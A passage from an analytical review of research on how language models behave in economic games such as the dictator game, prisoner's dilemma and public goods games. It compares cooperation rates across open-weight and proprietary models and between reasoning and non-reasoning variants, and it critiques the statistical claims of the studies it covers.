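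Most of the models typically split the money equally. When Grok, Gemini and Llama departed from an equal split, they often gave away more than half, while Qwen tended more to keep the larger share. DeepSeek and Claude were the most consistent. The generous group and the consistent pair each include both open-weight and proprietary models, so the results do not support a difference by openness. Qwen is the only open-weight model that might suggest such a difference, but it is also much smaller than the other three. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models all gave more than human dictators did.

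Einwiller and colleagues also varied the system prompt, which contains a provider's hidden instructions to the model. They tried an empty prompt, three short ones such as "You are an assistant", and four long ones associated with real products. The short prompts changed little for most models. The long DeepSeek and Grok prompts made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, while Claude's had no significant effect. A company could therefore change how generous its service appears without retraining the model. Smaller details also mattered. For example, Gemini gave away far more when the sum was in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin".

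Human dictators give about 28% on average, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), a tournament of 25 models, reports 20% to 30% as the typical human range. A model that gives half may be more generous than people, or it may be choosing the most obvious number. In *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafaï (2025) tested this with ChatGPT-3.5 by changing how much the recipient received for each unit given. A fair or altruistic player should respond predictably to that change. Dodivers and Rafaï concluded that ChatGPT-3.5's equal split was better explained as a focal point, an answer that stands out from the alternatives.

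A small instruction can move models away from an equal split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3.1 8B gave 46% of the money with a neutral prompt and 49% when the prompt described it as generous, but 22% when they changed that word to one meaning selfish. Ferraz, Schwieren and colleagues (2025), in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, found that across 17 open-weight models playing the ultimatum game, the share of fair offers fell from 91% to 17% as the assigned personality became more selfish.

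Zhang, Wang and colleagues also changed Llama's gifts without changing the prompt. They identified patterns of internal activity that differed between the generous and selfish versions, then strengthened or weakened those patterns while the model answered. Adjusting the patterns in the generous direction moved the gifts towards an equal split, and the opposite adjustment moved the gifts towards zero. The same method changed behaviour in the ultimatum and public goods games but barely affected the answers to three reasoning puzzles. Outside researchers can run this kind of experiment only on models whose weights they can download.

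## A tournament of 25 models in 38 games

The money-dividing experiments often used only one or two models to represent a whole group. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which Felipe Affonso of Oklahoma State University released in April 2026, is much broader, covering 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 51,906 trials. The models scored similarly in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

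Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of how much a model cooperates, and groups the tables by developer rather than by openness. Regrouping the published scores by openness shows that proprietary models cooperate more than open-weight models across all 25 models, but less among the 16 that took the same test.

### How the tournament worked

A trial is one match, usually of ten rounds. The prompt gives the rules in words, the total number of rounds and a record of every earlier round, with no story or stated goal. The options are labeled with neutral letters such as J and F. Both the letters and their order vary at random, so the models' habits of picking certain letters, which complicate SEBench, should average out.

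Ten of the 38 games measure cooperation. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three are public goods games. The other three involve a shared resource, a restaurant bill split equally and a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded.

In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player nothing. The "harsh" version raises the lone defector's reward to 7. Two players who took turns defecting would average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating, so defecting in that version is not necessarily selfish.

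Sixteen of the 25 models, mostly cheaper ones, took a cross-play test, in which they played each other, themselves and a set of fixed programs, with five trials of each combination. The other nine are proprietary models that Affonso calls frontier models. They cost 10 to 30 times more per trial, so they played only the fixed programs, once per combination. The programs include one that always cooperates, one that always defects, tit-for-tat (which copies the opponent's last move) and grim trigger (which cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the match).

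### Similar skill, different cooperation

Affonso uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, to compare the spread of scores. It is 0.06 for coordination, where scores lie between 0.62 and 0.85, and 0.11 for strategic depth, which covers games that reward thinking several steps ahead. The coefficient for the published cooperation rates is 0.52. These rates average 39%, close to the 37% that a review of experiments found for people playing the prisoner's dilemma once.

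The table gives each model's cooperation rate, followed by its rate in rounds just after the opponent cooperated or defected.

| Model | Weights | Test | Cooperation rate | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Proprietary | Frontier | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Proprietary | Frontier | 70.9% | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Proprietary | Frontier | 70.4% | 90.4% | 4.1% |
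| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Proprietary | Frontier | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Proprietary | Cross-play | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Proprietary | Frontier | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Proprietary | Frontier | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Proprietary | Cross-play | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | Open (hosted version) | Cross-play | 49.4% | 70.7% | 7.4% |
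| GPT-5.4 | Proprietary | Frontier | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Proprietary | Cross-play | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (thinking) | Proprietary | Cross-play | 39.3% | 67.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Proprietary | Cross-play | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| Ministral 14B | Open | Cross-play | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Cross-play | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
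| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | Frontier | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | Cross-play | 31.0% | 54.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Proprietary | Cross-play | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Proprietary | Cross-play | 26.5% | 50.1% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.3 | Proprietary | Frontier | 23.0% | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | Cross-play | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
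| GPT-4.1 Nano | Proprietary | Cross-play | 15.1% | 35.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Proprietary | Cross-play | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Proprietary | Cross-play | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Proprietary | Cross-play | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Models with high cooperation rates were not generous in every game. When two players each demanded a share of 100 tokens and got nothing if their demands totaled more than 100, the models' average demands were between 32% and 51%, whether or not they cooperated in other games. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in only a fifth of rounds, but its trust score was 0.59, slightly above the Claude average of 0.57. The trust score is based on games such as sending money to a partner who may not return any.

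### Rewarding cooperation and punishing defection

Most of the models are reciprocators, meaning that they cooperate much more often after the opponent has cooperated than after it has defected. Affonso calls a model a strict reciprocator if it cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. All six Claude entries and Qwen 3.5 Flash meet this definition. Affonso labels the three Gemini 3 models grudge-holders, meaning that they forgive less than 3% of the time. GPT-4.1 also fits that definition, with a forgiveness rate of 1.5%, but appears in the table as a strict reciprocator, so holding grudges is less specific to Google's models than the labels suggest. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash defected almost regardless of what the opponent did.

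Google's models were also unforgiving in an earlier tournament. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* reports that Gemini returned to cooperation about 3% of the time after an opponent exploited it, compared with 16% to 47% for OpenAI's model and 63% for Claude. Claude's figure is far above the 4% to 9% in the table, but the earlier measure counts only rounds right after Claude cooperated and its opponent defected, while Affonso counts every round after a defection, including long runs of mutual defection.

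Llama 3.3 70B reversed the usual pattern by cooperating less often after the opponent cooperated (14.3% of rounds) than after the opponent defected (22.2%), so an opponent could get slightly more cooperation from it by defecting. Affonso finds no known strategy that fits this behavior and does not identify a cause.

The payoffs may explain Llama's behavior. In the standard game, a player who cooperates gives up 2 points if the opponent cooperates (scoring 3 instead of 5) but only 1 point if the opponent defects (0 instead of 1). A model would behave as Llama did if it expected the opponent to repeat its last move and cooperated more when that meant giving up fewer points. Llama's choices in MoralSim's privacy dilemma fit the same explanation. In the "mild" version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gives up more by cooperating when the opponent defects, so Llama's pattern should reverse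 if the explanation is right. The published table combines all the games, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

Because most models reciprocate, their cooperation rates depend heavily on their opponents. After the first round, a model's cooperation rate is

rate = q × (rate after cooperation) + (1 − q) × (rate after defection)

where q is the share of rounds that follow a cooperative move by the opponent. For Claude Opus 4.6, q was 72%, and for Claude Haiku 4.5, in the cross-play test, it was 50%. If q had been 50% for both, their rates would have been 49% and 37%, a gap of 12 points instead of the published 32. This correction is rough, and may go too far, because a cooperative model also draws more cooperation from programs such as tit-for-tat. Still, much of what looks like a difference between large and small Claude models could come from the different tests.

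### The last round

The prompt tells the model when the match will end. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so a self-interested player defects there. If both players expect this, they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, leads back to defection in round 1. People follow this reasoning only partly, and typically still cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. Affonso reports round-by-round rates for nine models.

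| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0.0% |

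Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its matches in each of the first nine rounds, then never in the tenth. Gemini 3.1 Pro had cooperated less often, but it also stopped completely in the last round, and Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell sharply. GPT-4.1 did nearly the same as Gemini 3 Pro, so the last-round drop isn't unique to Google's models.

A purely self-interested player could cooperate while it might be rewarded for doing so, then stop when it no longer could be. Gemini 3 Pro's average of 56.2% is therefore weak evidence that it would give up points for the other player. In the last round, where a player can only lose points by cooperating, it was no more cooperative than GPT-5 Nano.

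Three of the four larger Claude models kept cooperating in more than half of their last rounds. Affonso suggests that these models treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but acknowledges that they may not apply backward induction. The results mainly show that the end of the match had little effect on how often they cooperated. Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in round 10 as in round 9, and many of its remaining defections were probably responses to programs that had just defected. Sonnet 4.5's rate, however, fell by almost half.

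*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) later found similar variety among models playing 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted opponents. In the last round, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 ranged from sustained cooperation to systematic defection, while the older Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mostly played as they had in earlier rounds.

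Model size may also matter. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the smaller models it tested played the same way whether or not the game had a known end. The most capable model tested took the known end into account but did not defect more in the final round. A small model that cooperates throughout may therefore be ignoring the known end rather than being generous. None of the nine models in the table above has open weights, so the table can't show whether open-weight models play the final rounds differently. Affonso does, however, describe the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 as steady across all ten rounds.

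### Drift between generations

Cooperation fell sharply among OpenAI's small models and rose among Google's. Affonso describes OpenAI's fall as 33-fold, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. That comparison mixes sizes, because Nano is a smaller class of model than Mini. Within each class the change is smaller but still large:

| Class | Earlier | Middle | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
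| OpenAI Nano | – | GPT-4.1 Nano, 15.1% | GPT-5 Nano, 1.5% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |

GPT-5 Mini defects in 94% of rounds, roughly double GPT-4o Mini's 50%, and cooperates about one-eighth as often. Affonso also overstates this difference, warning that a company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often.

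All the models in this table took the cross-play test. Differences in their opponents' behaviour cannot explain these trends. Even after an opponent had just cooperated, the cooperation rate fell from 67% for GPT-4o Mini to 11% for GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 13% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 84% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 Mini's low rate is consistent with its very low offers in the ultimatum game.

The trends do not extend to the larger models. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 53.7% of rounds, GPT-5.3 in 23.0% and GPT-5.4 in 48.4%, which puts OpenAI's newest model in the tournament close to GPT-4o Mini's rate. Affonso takes GPT-5.4's score as a sign that larger models of the same generation cooperate more, but GPT-5.3 scored less than half as high, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Cooperation fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the opposite of the trend in Google's Flash models.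 Each of these frontier scores rests on only 56 to 90 trials. The trial counts should be equal, because all nine models were meant to face the same set of programs, and the gaps in the data may have changed the mix of games.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) reports the opposite trend for OpenAI on a different test. Each model wrote 75 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma (25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral) and converted them into code. A simulation then started with four agents of each attitude and let the more successful attitudes spread until only one was left. Under the basic prompt, the aggressive attitude took over in 2% of 500 runs with GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies, compared with 14% for GPT-4o's in an earlier study. The figure for Claude hardly changed, going from 4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2% with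 Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These results make it risky to describe OpenAI's models in general as becoming more selfish, but they do not refute the decline that Affonso found. GPT-5.4 Mini is newer than GPT-5 Mini, and the simulation measures how well a model's aggressive strategies do against its cooperative ones, not which attitude the model would choose.

### The scores by openness

Five of the 25 models count as open-weight: DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B, Ministral 14B and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Qwen 3.5 Flash is a doubtful case because Epoch AI classes it as closed. The table averages the published cooperation rates, giving every model equal weight.

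| Models compared | Open-weight | Proprietary | Open-weight minus proprietary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 34.9% | 40.5% | −5.6 points |
| The 16 in the cross-play test | 34.9% | 28.3% | +6.6 points |
| The same 16, with Qwen 3.5 Flash as proprietary | 31.2% | 30.0% | +1.2 points |

The direction reverses because the nine frontier models, which average 55.4%, raise the proprietary average in the first row. These models played only fixed programs, a test that no open-weight model took, so the first row compares groups that were not all tested the same way.

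The second row is a fairer comparison, but it doesn't show that open-weight models are more cooperative. The 6.6-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points, which reflects how much the models within each group differ. All five open-weight scores, from 19.9% to 49.4%, also fall within the proprietary range of 1.5% to 56.8% on the same test. Reclassifying one model removes most of the gap.

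Even the cross-play test may not have given every model the same opponents. The number of trials credited to each model falls from 4,532 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 1,529 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, in steps that average 200. That is close to the 190 trials in a full set of matches between two models (38 games × 5 trials). The most likely explanation is that Affonso credited each match to only one of the two players. In that case, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score includes matches against every other model in the test, while Qwen 3.5 Flash's includes only matches against itself and the fixed programs. The five open-weight models have the five lowest counts, so this would affect open-weight and proprietary models differently.

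The formula for q can be used to correct roughly for unequal opponents by estimating each model's result if its opponents had cooperated half the time. With this correction, the open-weight models average 32.4% and the proprietary models 26.4% in the cross-play test, so unequal opponents do not seem to account for the gap of about 6 points there. Across all 25 models, the same correction removes the proprietary lead, and the two groups average 32.4% and 32.2%.

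The two groups' trust scores are also nearly equal. Weighting the developer averages that Affonso reports by number of models gives 0.47 for the open-weight group and 0.46 for the proprietary group.

### Does the developer predict cooperation?

Affonso states that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation does. The table cited for this claim gives each developer's average and range, but no measure of explained variation and no data on size, reasoning ability or generation. In the notes on method, Affonso says that there are too few models per developer for formal tests. Meta, Mistral and Alibaba have only one model each, so their averages cannot show whether models from the same developer behave alike.

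Some of the averages also appear to be wrong, because they don't match the scores of the individual models. Affonso reports averages of 55.2% for Anthropic, 28.3% for OpenAI and 32.2% for Google, but the model scores average 60.2%, 29.6% and 35.3%. Weighting each model by its number of trials doesn't reproduce the reported averages either.

The individual scores can be used to test the claim. If x is a model's score, m the average of all the models, and n and d the number of models and the average score for one developer, then

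share explained by developer = Σ n(d − m)² / Σ(x − m)²

The first sum runs over developers and the second over models. The share is never zero in practice, because even random groups differ somewhat. Randomly dividing N models into k groups explains (k − 1) / (N − 1) of the variation on average.

| Models | Share explained by developer | Average for random groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 40% | 25% |
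| The 16 in the cross-play test | 26% | 40% |
| The nine frontier models | 69% | 25% |

Across all 25 models, grouping by developer explains somewhat more of the variation in scores than grouping at random, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Which of the two tests a model took explains 36% of the variation, almost as much as which of the seven developers made it. Within the cross-play test, grouping by developer explains less of the variation than random grouping does on average. OpenAI's scores there range from 1.5% to 50.3% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so knowing the developer does little to predict any one model's score.

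Zúñiga Bolívar also calls the developer the strongest correlate of the results, but warns against treating it as a cause. Each developer's model wrote its own code, so differences in programming skill may have affected the outcome. The two Google models also differed from each other, and which one produced more aggression depended on the prompt. With the basic prompt, aggression took over in 2% of runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, the figures were 24% for Flash and 19% for Pro.

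How the opponent plays can matter far more than which model is playing. In the experiment with older models, de Melo and colleagues compared Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and a group of people against opponents that followed either a generous or an exploitative strategy. Partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors, was 0.56 for the opponent's strategy and 0.05 for who was playing. The three models come from different developers, so a ranking of developers depends heavily on which opponents the experimenter picks.

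Affonso's tournament does not include both open-weight and proprietary models from any single developer. A difference between the two groups could therefore equally be a difference between the developers of the proprietary models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) and those of the open-weight models (DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba).

The evidence is much stronger for one developer, Anthropic. The four larger Claude models scored between 69.0% and 71.5%, and no other model scored above 57%. The five frontier models from OpenAI and Google averaged 43% on the same test. If developer made no difference, the chance of Anthropic's four models taking the top four of nine places would be 1 in 126. The four are closely related, so they are not really independent cases. But they also keep the top four places among all 25 models after the correction for opponents' behaviour, and Claude 4.5 Opus had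 the highest score on the prisoner's dilemmas of GT-HarmBench.

The models' written reasoning shows a similar pattern. Affonso compared the vocabulary of 41,520 explanations using a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to +1. A positive score means that a model's wording is closer to that of its own developer's other models than to that of other developers' models. Claude models averaged 0.48 and OpenAI models averaged −0.60. When the Claude models were excluded, explanations from the same developer's models were no more alike than explanations from different developers' models.

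Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated less than the larger Claude models. Its cooperation rate was about 40% with or without thinking, lower than those of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in the same test. Affonso attributes the 30-point difference within Anthropic to the greater capability of the larger models, but Haiku is also the only Claude model that took the cross-play test. Running Haiku against the fixed programs alone would show how much of the difference comes from the model rather than the test.

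## Reasoning models against their non-reasoning relatives

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. If this makes a model more selfish, open-weight models would look more selfish in a benchmark where they include a larger share of reasoning models than the proprietary group does, even if publishing the weights had no effect. SEBench, MoralSim and the tournament all include both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

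Comparing OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with Meta's Llama reveals little about the effect of reasoning, because the two also differ in developer, training data and size. Comparing o1 with OpenAI's GPT-4o removes some of these differences. Li and Shirado (2025) made five such comparisons in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, assuming that models released by one developer within months of each other share most of their training data and design. Outsiders can't check this for proprietary models, and the extra training that teaches a model to reason could also change its choices in other ways. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the older models and newer reasoning models they compared also differ in training data, size and safety tuning.

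Some models allow reasoning to be turned on or off, so the same weights can be tested both ways. This rules out differences in training as an explanation, but it tests only whether writing out the reasoning changes the choice. A model trained to reason may choose differently from its predecessors even with reasoning turned off.

### Five pairs in six games

Li and Shirado ran each model 100 times on six one-round games. The prompts stated no goal and described future interaction as uncertain. Three of the games measure cooperation. In the dictator game, the model divides 100 points, and in the other two cooperation games, it either keeps all 100 or gives them all away. The Claude and Qwen pairs each consist of a single model run with thinking off and on.

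| Without → with reasoning | Weights | Dictator game, share given | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | Public goods game, cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | Proprietary | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | Proprietary | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Proprietary | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Open | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
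| Qwen3-30B | Open | 50% → 10% | 100% → 0% | 64% → 0% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in all 15 comparisons, and only DeepSeek's 3-point fall in the prisoner's dilemma was not statistically significant. In the public goods game, average cooperation fell from 98% to 38% in the proprietary pairs and from 44% to 0% in the open-weight pairs. The open-weight models cooperated less both with and without reasoning, so reasoning doesn't explain the gap between the groups, but two families are too few to attribute it to open weights.

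Two of the models, Claude and Qwen, can be run with thinking on or off. Turning it on lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 4 points for Claude and by 100 for Qwen. Thinking doesn't have to lead to a selfish choice, and its effect seems to depend heavily on the model.

The prompt's layout may exaggerate some of the falls in cooperation. The cooperative choice was always option A, and Li and Shirado recommend randomising the order in future work. Reasoning tends to weaken a model's preference for a position, so a non-reasoning model that favoured A would seem less generous once it reasoned. But position bias can't explain all of the falls, because models answer the dictator game with a number, and the reasoning model gave less there too in all five pairs.

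Li and Shirado also used prompts to make GPT-4o reason. When it answered the public goods question directly, it cooperated in 96% of trials. Requiring five or six written steps cut that rate by about 60%, and requiring 15 cut it to 33%. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. In one five-step trial, the last step was about maximising self-interest, which the prompt had not mentioned. GPT-4o may have been treating the game as a textbook exercise, as it may have done in MoralSim.

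The other three games measure costly punishment. In the ultimatum game, the model names the smallest offer it would accept. In the remaining two, it can give up 6 points to take 30 from a partner who failed to return its gift, or from a player who took points from someone else. A player who cares only about its own points in that round would never give up the 6 points.

| Without → with reasoning | Smallest offer accepted | Punished its own partner | Punished for a third player |
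|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10% → 7% | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9% → 8% | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% → 22% | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10% → 22% | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28% → 21% | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% |

All five reasoning versions punished their own partner less often. In the other two games, reasoning made Claude and DeepSeek slightly more willing to punish and the other three less willing, a split that doesn't match the one between open-weight and proprietary models. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed to the public good but always spent points to punish a player who had taken another's, so pure self-interest doesn't describe it well.

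In a final experiment, groups of four played ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. These totals appear to be gains above the points the players were given, and the maximum gain was 4,000 per group. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o in the early rounds by free-riding. GPT-4o then contributed less, and o1's advantage shrank.

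### A public goods game with optional punishment

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents running the same model play a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two institutions, only one of which has a system of punishment. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its institution's pool. The experimenters multiply each pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the institution's members. If all seven agents join the same institution, each token contributed returns only 1.6 / 7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the contributor.

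In the sanctioning institution, members also receive 20 tokens for rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent adds one token to another member's payoff or removes three. If every member contributes fully and nobody spends tokens on sanctions, each agent earns 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributes. Punishment is itself a public good, since the punisher spends the tokens and everyone gains from any better behaviour that follows.

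The table counts a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

| Model | Weights | Reasoning | Average contribution | Free-riding | Pattern over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Open | No | 18.7 | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o-mini | Proprietary | No | 14.9 | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | No | 14.3 | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
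| GPT-4o | Proprietary | No | 13.7 | 0% | Increasingly cooperative |
| o3-mini, high effort | Proprietary | Yes | 12.6 | 30% | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Proprietary | Yes | 11.1 | 0% | Fixed |
| o3-mini, low effort | Proprietary | Yes | 9.3 | 7% | Fixed |
| o1-preview | Proprietary | Yes | 9.2 | 51% | Unstable |
| o1-mini | Proprietary | Yes | 5.4 | 69% | Increasingly defecting |

People in the experiment that inspired this design contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and by the end 93% of them had joined the sanctioning institution. They punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite. Llama and DeepSeek-V3 joined the sanctioning institution in more than 98% of cases, but o1-mini did so in only 28%. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

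Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model, but "free-riders" describes only some of them. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed about half its tokens each round, which looks more like a fixed rule than a calculation. Its average contribution also rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests. The high-effort and o1-preview figures each come from a single run, so both the trend and the ranking are uncertain.

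The experiment does not pair any reasoning model with a close non-reasoning relative. Every reasoning model it tested comes from OpenAI, and both open-weight models are non-reasoning, so it cannot show how an open-weight reasoning model would play. GPT-4o-mini, a traditional model, earned less per round than three of the five reasoning entries, although Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the traditional models as earning more.

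### Pairs with little or no difference

On SEBench, Zhang and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 about 3 points less selfish than DeepSeek-V3. The 2026 tournament, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, has three pairs:

| Pair | Cooperation without thinking (95% interval) | Cooperation with thinking (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% (36.5–43.1) | 39.3% (36.0–42.6) |
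| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% (26.0–31.0) | 26.5% (24.1–28.9) |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 31.0% (27.8–34.3) | 36.6% (33.5–39.8) |

All three pairs scored higher with reasoning in games that reward planning ahead, so reasoning did affect how the models played, but it didn't make them clearly less cooperative. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than V3, and the difference is about 2.4 times its standard error if each match counts as independent. R1 cooperated more overall because it was more willing to cooperate after a defection, even though it cooperated slightly less often than V3 after an opponent cooperated.

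Game length may explain part of the conflict with Li and Shirado. In a ten-round match, a model that reasons about consequences may cooperate to avoid retaliation, whereas in a single round the same reasoning leads more directly to keeping the points.

The comparison models also differed. In an earlier version of their paper, Li and Shirado report average response times of 1.9 seconds for GPT-4o and 25.9 for o1, so GPT-4o probably wrote very little before choosing. In the tournament, the standard models often explained their moves in visible text. Most of GPT-4o's drop in cooperation came within the first five or six steps of reasoning, so switching on thinking may not reduce cooperation much further in a standard model that already explains its moves.

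Models that write no reasoning don't always cooperate either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that, without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time in one game with a history length of 1, but only 25% with a history length of 80. Gemma-3-12B stayed at about 100% throughout. GPT-OSS-20B's results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points at a history length of 40. A non-reasoning model's score can therefore depend on how much game history the prompt includes, and a single run may be misleading.

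### Forty-one open-weight models

Kumar and colleagues ran the broadest test, which covers 41 models, 13 of which count as thinking models. By default, ten copies of a model play in two groups of five, and each model completes 50 simulations of every game.

| Game | Choice | Best for everyone | Selfish benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Costly effort from 0 to 10, with a reward set by the lowest effort of all ten players | 10 | 0 |
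| Common pool | Take 0 to 10 tokens; the remainder triples and is shared | 0 | 10 |
| Common pool with sanctions | The same, followed by a chance to pay to fine members of one's own group | 0 | 10 |
| Collective risk | Contribute 0 to 10 tokens a round; if the total misses 100, everyone may lose their savings | About 1 a round | 0 |
| O-ring | Pay for 0 to 10 units of work; one idle member ruins the team's output | 6 | 0 |
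| Public goods | Keep 10 tokens, or give them to one's own group or to all players | All to own group | Keep all |

Kumar and colleagues score each simulation from 0, the best outcome for everyone, to 1, the selfish benchmark. They then fit a regression to 89,475 simulations. In simplified form, it is

score = baseline + b₁ × log₁₀(size) + b₂ × thinking + b₃ × mathematics score + prompt and group size + game + family + model + error

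"Thinking" is 1 for a thinking model and 0 for any other, so b₂ estimates how much closer thinking models are to selfish play when the other terms are equal. The regression is hierarchical, so it gives each family and each model its own adjustment but pulls these adjustments towards the average when there is little data. It is also Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a range of plausible values.

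The estimate of b₂ is 0.021, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.110. Thinking models were closer to the selfish benchmark by about 2% of the distance between it and the best outcome for everyone, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% closer to the best outcome for everyone to 11% closer to the selfish benchmark. Size had a clearer effect, with a model ten times larger being about 6% closer to the best outcome for everyone.

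This is good evidence against a large average effect in these games, but the regression compares all 13 thinking models with the other 28 models, rather than the same weights with thinking on and off. Only about five of the 13 have a non-thinking counterpart in the set (one small Granite model and four sizes of Qwen3), and Kumar and colleagues report no separate result for these pairs.

The average may also combine opposite effects in different games. In the two common-pool games and the public goods game, a selfish player does best by taking or keeping everything, whatever the others do. In the other three, doing one's share is also in a player's own interest if everyone else does theirs. In the weakest-link game, for example, a player whose nine partners all choose 10 earns 10 by matching them and 9 by choosing 9. Careful reasoning could therefore increase cooperation in these three games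 and reduce it in the others, leaving an average effect near zero. The regression has no term for a difference in the effect of reasoning between the two groups of games.

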